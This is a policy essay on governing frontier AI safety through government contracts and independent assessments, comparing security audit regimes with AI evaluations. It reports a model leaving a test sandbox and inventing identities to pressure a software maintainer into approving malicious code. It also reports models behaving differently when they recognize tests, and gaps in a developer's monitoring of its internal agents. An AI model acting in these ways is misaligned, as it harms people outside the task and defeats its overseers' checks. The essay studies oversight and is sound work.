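In this dispute the government asked for less caution than the developer would have chosen, while most proposals to use purchasing for AI safety assume it will ask for more. GSA's first draft of its AI clause, published a week after the ban, went in the same direction as the dispute. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the draft would have given the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". These terms would have affected the filters and usage rules around a model rather than its training.

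The firm noticed that the draft's limits on refusals conflicted with its demand for truthful answers, because developers often make a model refuse where they think its answers are unreliable. GSA later narrowed the clause but kept its power to override a developer's terms of service.

The same kind of clause could therefore require stronger safeguards under one administration and remove them under the next. A developer can refuse, as Anthropic did, partly because it can afford to lose the sale, a risk Lockheed Martin could not have taken. Low dependence on government sales makes it harder for officials to impose safety rules, but it also helps a developer keep limits that officials dislike.

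The government also depends on its suppliers, and officials have less power over a developer when no competitor offers an equally good model. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. By the middle of the month, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force under one of the two laws, senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

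### How far did the pressure spread?

Direct revenue may understate the pressure, because developers also sell to companies that sell to the government. The ban provides some evidence. Defense contractors whose products used Claude began reviewing whether to drop it. An Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

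Anthropic's executives predicted that a full ban would cost the company 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. If the overall loss were at least $2 billion, it would be at least ten times the Pentagon's $200 million contract ceiling and at least about 7 percent of $30 billion in revenue. The company was asking for an emergency court order at the time, so it had a reason to predict large losses.

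Much of the threatened loss came from Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity", which went far beyond a purchasing rule. *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that, read literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from the supplier of chips it needs to survive. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and provide its cloud computing, also sell to the Pentagon and would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Lin struck down this part of the order. The appeals court's ruling allows a narrower restriction, which bars contractors from using Claude on defense work but not for other customers.

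The government's approval also seems to matter less to other buyers than Anthropic feared. Anthropic's head of public sector sales said the designation would hurt sales to private customers, but the company's annualized revenue passed $30 billion soon afterward. That is weak evidence that the designation was harmless, because Lin blocked most of the ban within a month and demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

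### Does the accessibility precedent carry over?

Section 508, the accessibility rule for federal technology purchases, is the usual example of a purchasing rule that changed commercial products.

The accessibility example is weaker than it sounds. Tillipman gives no figures on how many products changed, and disability lawsuits and international web standards were also pushing companies to make their products accessible. Accessibility paperwork seems to have spread more reliably than accessible products. Vendors usually write the documents that buyers ask for, much like a self-assessment under SP 800-171. In a 2023 review, GSA found that less than 30 percent of the government's own most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standard.

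The precedent also depended on vendors finding it cheaper to maintain one product than two. Anthropic already had a separate government version of its models with different limits. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A federal rule about refusals could therefore change only the government version. Requirements to protect model weights from theft or to test models before release would probably affect the public version too, because a developer is likely to use the same staff and computers for both.

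### Tillipman's forecast

Tillipman expects the voluntary framework for testing frontier models to become a condition of federal business, and she describes three ways it could happen. Congress could write the condition into law, as it did with Section 508. The White House could order it, and OMB and the FAR Council could turn the order into contract terms. Or individual agencies could favor bidders that took part, without a government-wide rule.

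She thinks suppliers will mostly comply, because contractors tend to fight over the terms but rarely leave. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government also writes the rules and decides who may bid. In May 2026, *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) described the same strategy, calling federal contracts the administration's "mechanism of influence" over the developers.

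The developers' quick welcome of the June order supports Tillipman's forecast, especially since Anthropic was suing the government at the time. But giving officials a model up to 30 days early is a small burden for a developer, so the welcome does not show how developers would respond to a heavier one. Anthropic's refusal in February suggests that developers will resist a term they see as contrary to their purpose, even when the penalty is severe.

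Tillipman objects mainly to the secrecy. She argues that governing AI through individual contracts does little to restrain the government's own use of it but controls suppliers very effectively. A company that loses a bid can challenge the published terms of the competition, but probably not a classified test behind them. Opponents of the June order could call the White House about one document, but fighting thousands of separate solicitations would be much harder.

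The Anthropic dispute supports her on this point too. The public can read the negotiators' emails because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its records. If Anthropic had quietly accepted "all lawful uses", outsiders might never have learned which limits it gave up.

### Weak leverage and the case for a statute

Others doubt that purchasing rules can control the developers at all. Baker Botts warned that companies with little federal revenue might stop selling through GSA if the terms were too burdensome, leaving agencies with smaller and less capable suppliers. GSA softened its clause after companies objected, so the threat of leaving may have worked without anyone leaving. An agency that wants a costly safety requirement would face the same threat.

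Under a statute, developers could not escape the rules by giving up federal contracts. The minimum fine in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes to $365 million a year, nearly twice the maximum value of a Pentagon agreement. But Congress has not passed the bill, while agencies can change their contract terms in weeks.

Congress could also limit what the government does with the models it buys. Anthropic's ban on using its models for surveillance lasted only as long as the Pentagon accepted it, and the department could look for a supplier with fewer objections. A law against the same use would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought.

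## Could frontier AI safety be checked the way security controls are?

Whether the government sets safety rules through contracts or a statute, someone has to be able to check that a developer has met them. Security assessors can usually do this because SP 800-171 lists specific safeguards for specific computers. They could inspect a developer's filters, logs and access controls in much the same way. But there is no comparable, generally accepted test for what a frontier model can do or tends to do.

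### Two requirements side by side

One of the requirements the machine shop had not met was multifactor authentication. SP 800-171 requires it whenever administrators log in, and when anyone else logs in over a network. To check this, an assessor asks for a list of accounts, reads the login system's settings, and watches an administrator and an ordinary employee log in. If the list is complete and every account on it needs a second proof of identity, the shop meets the requirement.

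Now suppose a contract said that a model must not give an untrained person meaningful help in making a known chemical or biological weapon. An assessor would need several kinds of evidence:

- what the model can do with its safeguards off, for example how much further novices get with it than with a search engine
- how often skilled testers can get past the safeguards
- whether the safeguards cover every route by which customers reach the model
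- how much help counts as "meaningful", which somebody has to decide before any result can be a pass or a fail

Checking coverage is closest to ordinary security work, and a developer has already failed at it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, and changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Nobody had noticed the gap earlier, though an assessor with access to the logs might have.

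Testing the safeguards is harder. If testers make 1,000 varied attempts to get past them and all fail, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar attempts would succeed. That would still allow almost 3,000 successes in a million attempts. By contrast, the machine shop has perhaps 30 accounts, and an assessor can look at all of them. Determined users will also try things the testers did not think of. Models can also recognize tests and behave differently in them, so a good result is weaker evidence than seeing a login control work.

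This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because the two requirements are of different types. SP 800-171 requires the shop to use multifactor authentication, not to guarantee that nobody ever steals a drawing. A contract could likewise require a developer to run a filter on every conversation, and an assessor could check that almost as easily as a login. But the rule would have the same weakness as the security rules: a developer could pass with a filter that clever users get around, just as Exchange Online held a FedRAMP authorization when hackers got into it in 2023.

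### What a contract for a product can reach

A buyer can test what it buys. Much of what worries safety researchers happens elsewhere.

| Subject of the requirement | Example | Can a buyer of the finished model check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model cannot carry out a cyberattack above a set difficulty | Yes, though a low score may only mean the testers missed something |
| Behavior | The model does not deceive users or exceed its instructions | Partly, in the version and tasks the buyer can see |
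| Safeguards | Filters cover every conversation | For the government's version, which may differ from the public one |
| Security of model weights | Outsiders cannot copy the weights | Only if the contract covers the developer's own computers |
| Training | Training does not reward deception | Hardly |
| Internal use | The developer monitors the AI agents its own staff use | Hardly, if the government is not buying that model |

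SP 800-171 applied inside suppliers' own offices because they kept government drawings there. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act could do the same for the weights of models that the Defense Department acquires. Neither gives the government a reason to inspect a model that a developer keeps for itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers one such model, "Model 2", which it rates as slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5.

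Schoemaker's 2024 recommendations assumed that AI would arrive as a product, so auditors could assess one system without examining the company's wider practices. That was a reasonable assumption for cloud services. For frontier AI, however, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that testing the final version shortly before release misses too much. As an example, it traces a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to a much earlier stage of development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent.

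Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of inside work, but other evaluators' experience supports the argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. No test of a delivered product would have found these weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

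An agency has one way to consider more than the product it is buying. Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must judge whether the bidder is a responsible company. Tillipman notes that the officer may count participation in frontier-model testing in that judgment if it bears on the company's controls or security. A sale could then depend on how a developer runs its laboratory. But a losing bidder can more easily challenge a requirement that is less related to what the agency is buying.

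### Who checks the developers now

METR has deeper access to Anthropic than any other outside evaluator, and its work there in 2026 ranged from reading a document to working in the company's offices.

The October review was fairly shallow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of its August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The equivalent in a security assessment would be passing the machine shop because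 it had few drawings worth stealing. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

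METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first test of high access. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR's agreement let it disclose the redactions, but METR could not mark a requirement unmet, as a CMMC assessor can when a contractor withholds the evidence for it.

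Inside access was still useful. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. This gap is much smaller than MORSECORP's 246 points, but small differences matter near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk was low. Even a review of documents alone can catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

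OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access on September 12. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than he had promised.

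| Assessor | Who pays | Access | Publication | Who can refuse approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC assessment firm | The contractor | Every system within the assessment boundary | Results go to the Defense Department | The firm |
| FedRAMP assessor (older process) | The cloud provider | The cloud service | Report goes to agencies | An agency official |
| METR, October review | METR's donors | Internal version of one report | Anthropic could veto or redact | Nobody |
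| METR team inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can redact | Nobody |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Donors, in METR's case | Within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Nobody |
| CAISI | The government | Models before and after release, by agreement | Officials reportedly halted it in June 2026 | Nobody |

The last column shows the largest difference from the security programs. A developer that gets a bad report from METR or CAISI can still release the model, and no contract depends on the result. Even the power to refuse approval isn't enough. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High because too many agencies already relied on it.

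### Few developers, few assessors

CMMC needed assessors for about 76,000 companies, while a scheme for frontier AI would need them for perhaps six. The shortage of assessors that helped cause CMMC's third-party stage to fail should therefore not recur in the same form.

A shortage of qualified assessors could recur in frontier AI, even though the field is smaller. METR's eleven-week study took roughly 27 weeks of one person's work to answer one question about one company. If a full check covered ten such questions at six developers twice a year, it would occupy about 70 people full time. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. Seventy people would cost little compared with what developers spend, but they need rare skills, and the developers hire from the same pool. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague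 without the conflict review that person's work.

METR avoids the payment conflict that affects CMMC and FedRAMP and distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees, although it uses the companies' models for free.

But payment is only one kind of dependence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR staff have close social ties to developers' employees. METR also works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. METR had disclosed these ties itself, which counts in its favor but does not remove them. It also concedes that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

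Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the evaluators have no regulator behind them. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can penalize the bank. AI developers also choose their own assessors. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body meant to be independent of management, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax. That is better than letting executives choose, but it is still Anthropic's own process.

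Government assessors avoid many of these ties, but their mistakes can have worse results than a botched security assessment. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, as was then its practice, and the filters against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the model invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, and it has changed its practice. An assessor who watches someone log in to a server runs no such risk. CMMC requires assessment firms to meet SP 800-171,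 and anyone who tests frontier models needs at least an equivalent rule about containment.

### Years to bind, months to go stale

Security rules took years to bind suppliers, even when the standard itself was ready.

| Rule | Starting point | Binding on suppliers or services | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | OMB memo, December 2011 | Deadline for services already in use, June 2014 | 2.5 years |
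| SP 800-171 | NIST publication, June 2015 | Deadline for full implementation, December 2017 | 2.5 years |
| CMMC | First version, early 2020 | Self-assessment phase, November 2025 | Nearly 6 years |
| GSA's AI clause | First draft, March 2026 | Effective date, October 2026 | 7 months |

The best model in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was Opus 4.6. The company announced Mythos in April, was assessing Mythos 5 and Model 2 by mid-July, and released Opus 5 after that. If a new leading model arrives every two or three months, 10 to 15 would arrive during a 30-month lag. If METR is right that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it previously made in about two, 30 months at the new pace would equal five years at the old one.

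A rule that names a fixed test would become outdated soonest. Models now score so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research that the tests no longer tell them apart. Between its February and August reports, the company also revised its danger thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Contract language copied from the February versions would have been out of date before many agencies had put it in a solicitation. The Defense Department still holds its suppliers to Revision 2 of SP 800-171 more than two years after NIST replaced it. A similar delay would matter more for frontier models, which change far faster than security controls such as passwords.

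Some requirements would stay current longer, such as duties to guard weights, log internal use, report incidents or admit assessors, because they do not depend on which model is newest. GSA's clause shows that agencies can write terms like these in months. An agency could put these duties in the contract and leave the tests to a technical office that revises them often. But suppliers would then be agreeing to tests nobody has written yet, and if the tests were secret, like the NSA's classified benchmark, suppliers could not read the revisions.

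### Schoemaker's advice, two years on

Schoemaker knew that the first version of CMMC had failed, but he wrote before the Pentagon suspended the program's third-party stage. He recommended sorting AI systems by risk, auditing only the riskier ones, training contracting staff, using private auditors while the government keeps the final decision, and requiring suppliers to report incidents.

He argues for classifying AI systems by risk, pointing out that OMB's rules at the time treated an AI-guided sorting arm on an assembly line the same as an AI-guided missile seeker. That works for systems built for one job, but a frontier model can draft letters for one office and search for software flaws in another, so its risk depends on its abilities as well as its use. The June 2026 order's "covered frontier models" label is closer to what is needed, though it covers only hacking.

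The department suspended CMMC's revised version even though it followed his advice to limit audits to higher risks. The suspension is weak evidence about auditing AI developers, because the complaint was that tens of thousands of small firms could not afford the assessments. He cites estimates of about $37,000 a year for an outside assessment and $14,300 for a self-assessment. A developer with $30 billion in revenue can pay for a far more thorough audit.

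Training for government staff deserves more attention than it has had. Suppliers had to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) by the end of 2017, but the Defense Department did not set out instruction and yearly training for its own staff until 2020. Under GSA's AI clause, reports of weakened guardrails will go to contracting officers who may never have evaluated a model.

Schoemaker's recommendation to keep the final decision with the government has held up best. He drew it partly from Frank Kendall, later Secretary of the Air Force, who objected that CMMC let private firms decide who could bid for public work. The AI arrangements of 2026 have the opposite fault, because no official has to act on the careful reports their assessors write. Schoemaker also wanted a center of excellence to oversee the work. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but Tillipman points out that it lacks the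 money and legal backing.

Incident reporting carries over with a broader definition of an incident. A cyber incident usually has an attacker, while an AI incident can happen when a model is doing the job its owner gave it. Schoemaker also observed that many AI systems share components, so a failure in one may reveal a weakness in others. Defense contractors know to report break-ins, but AI developers would need a definition that also covers agents that exceed their instructions, including in the developers' own offices.

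### Evidence before standards

Recent proposals disagree about what assessors should do first. Apollo and Amodei want them to work inside AI companies, checking the companies' practices and commitments. Tillipman would spread the testing among accredited private assessors, so that no single institution has early access to every powerful model.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in the companies could join the debate over standards, and readers could judge which evaluators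 did good work.

The history of the Orange Book supports her view, since evaluators and vendors spent years arguing over what its criteria meant. NIST had an easier start with SP 800-171 because it cut the standard down from a catalog that agencies already used. AI safety has no such catalog. But METR's November study shows how hard her remedy is to carry out, since the public could not see most of the evidence that mattered. Government reviewers could read it in confidence, as agencies read FedRAMP packages, but that would leave out the independent scientists she wants to bring in.

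Her argument applies mainly to rules about what models can do or tend to do. Even without a settled science of misalignment, assessors can check whether a filter covers all of a developer's traffic, whether the developer monitors its internal agents, and whether it reported an incident on time. They could start with these checks while the research continues, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof that the model is safe.
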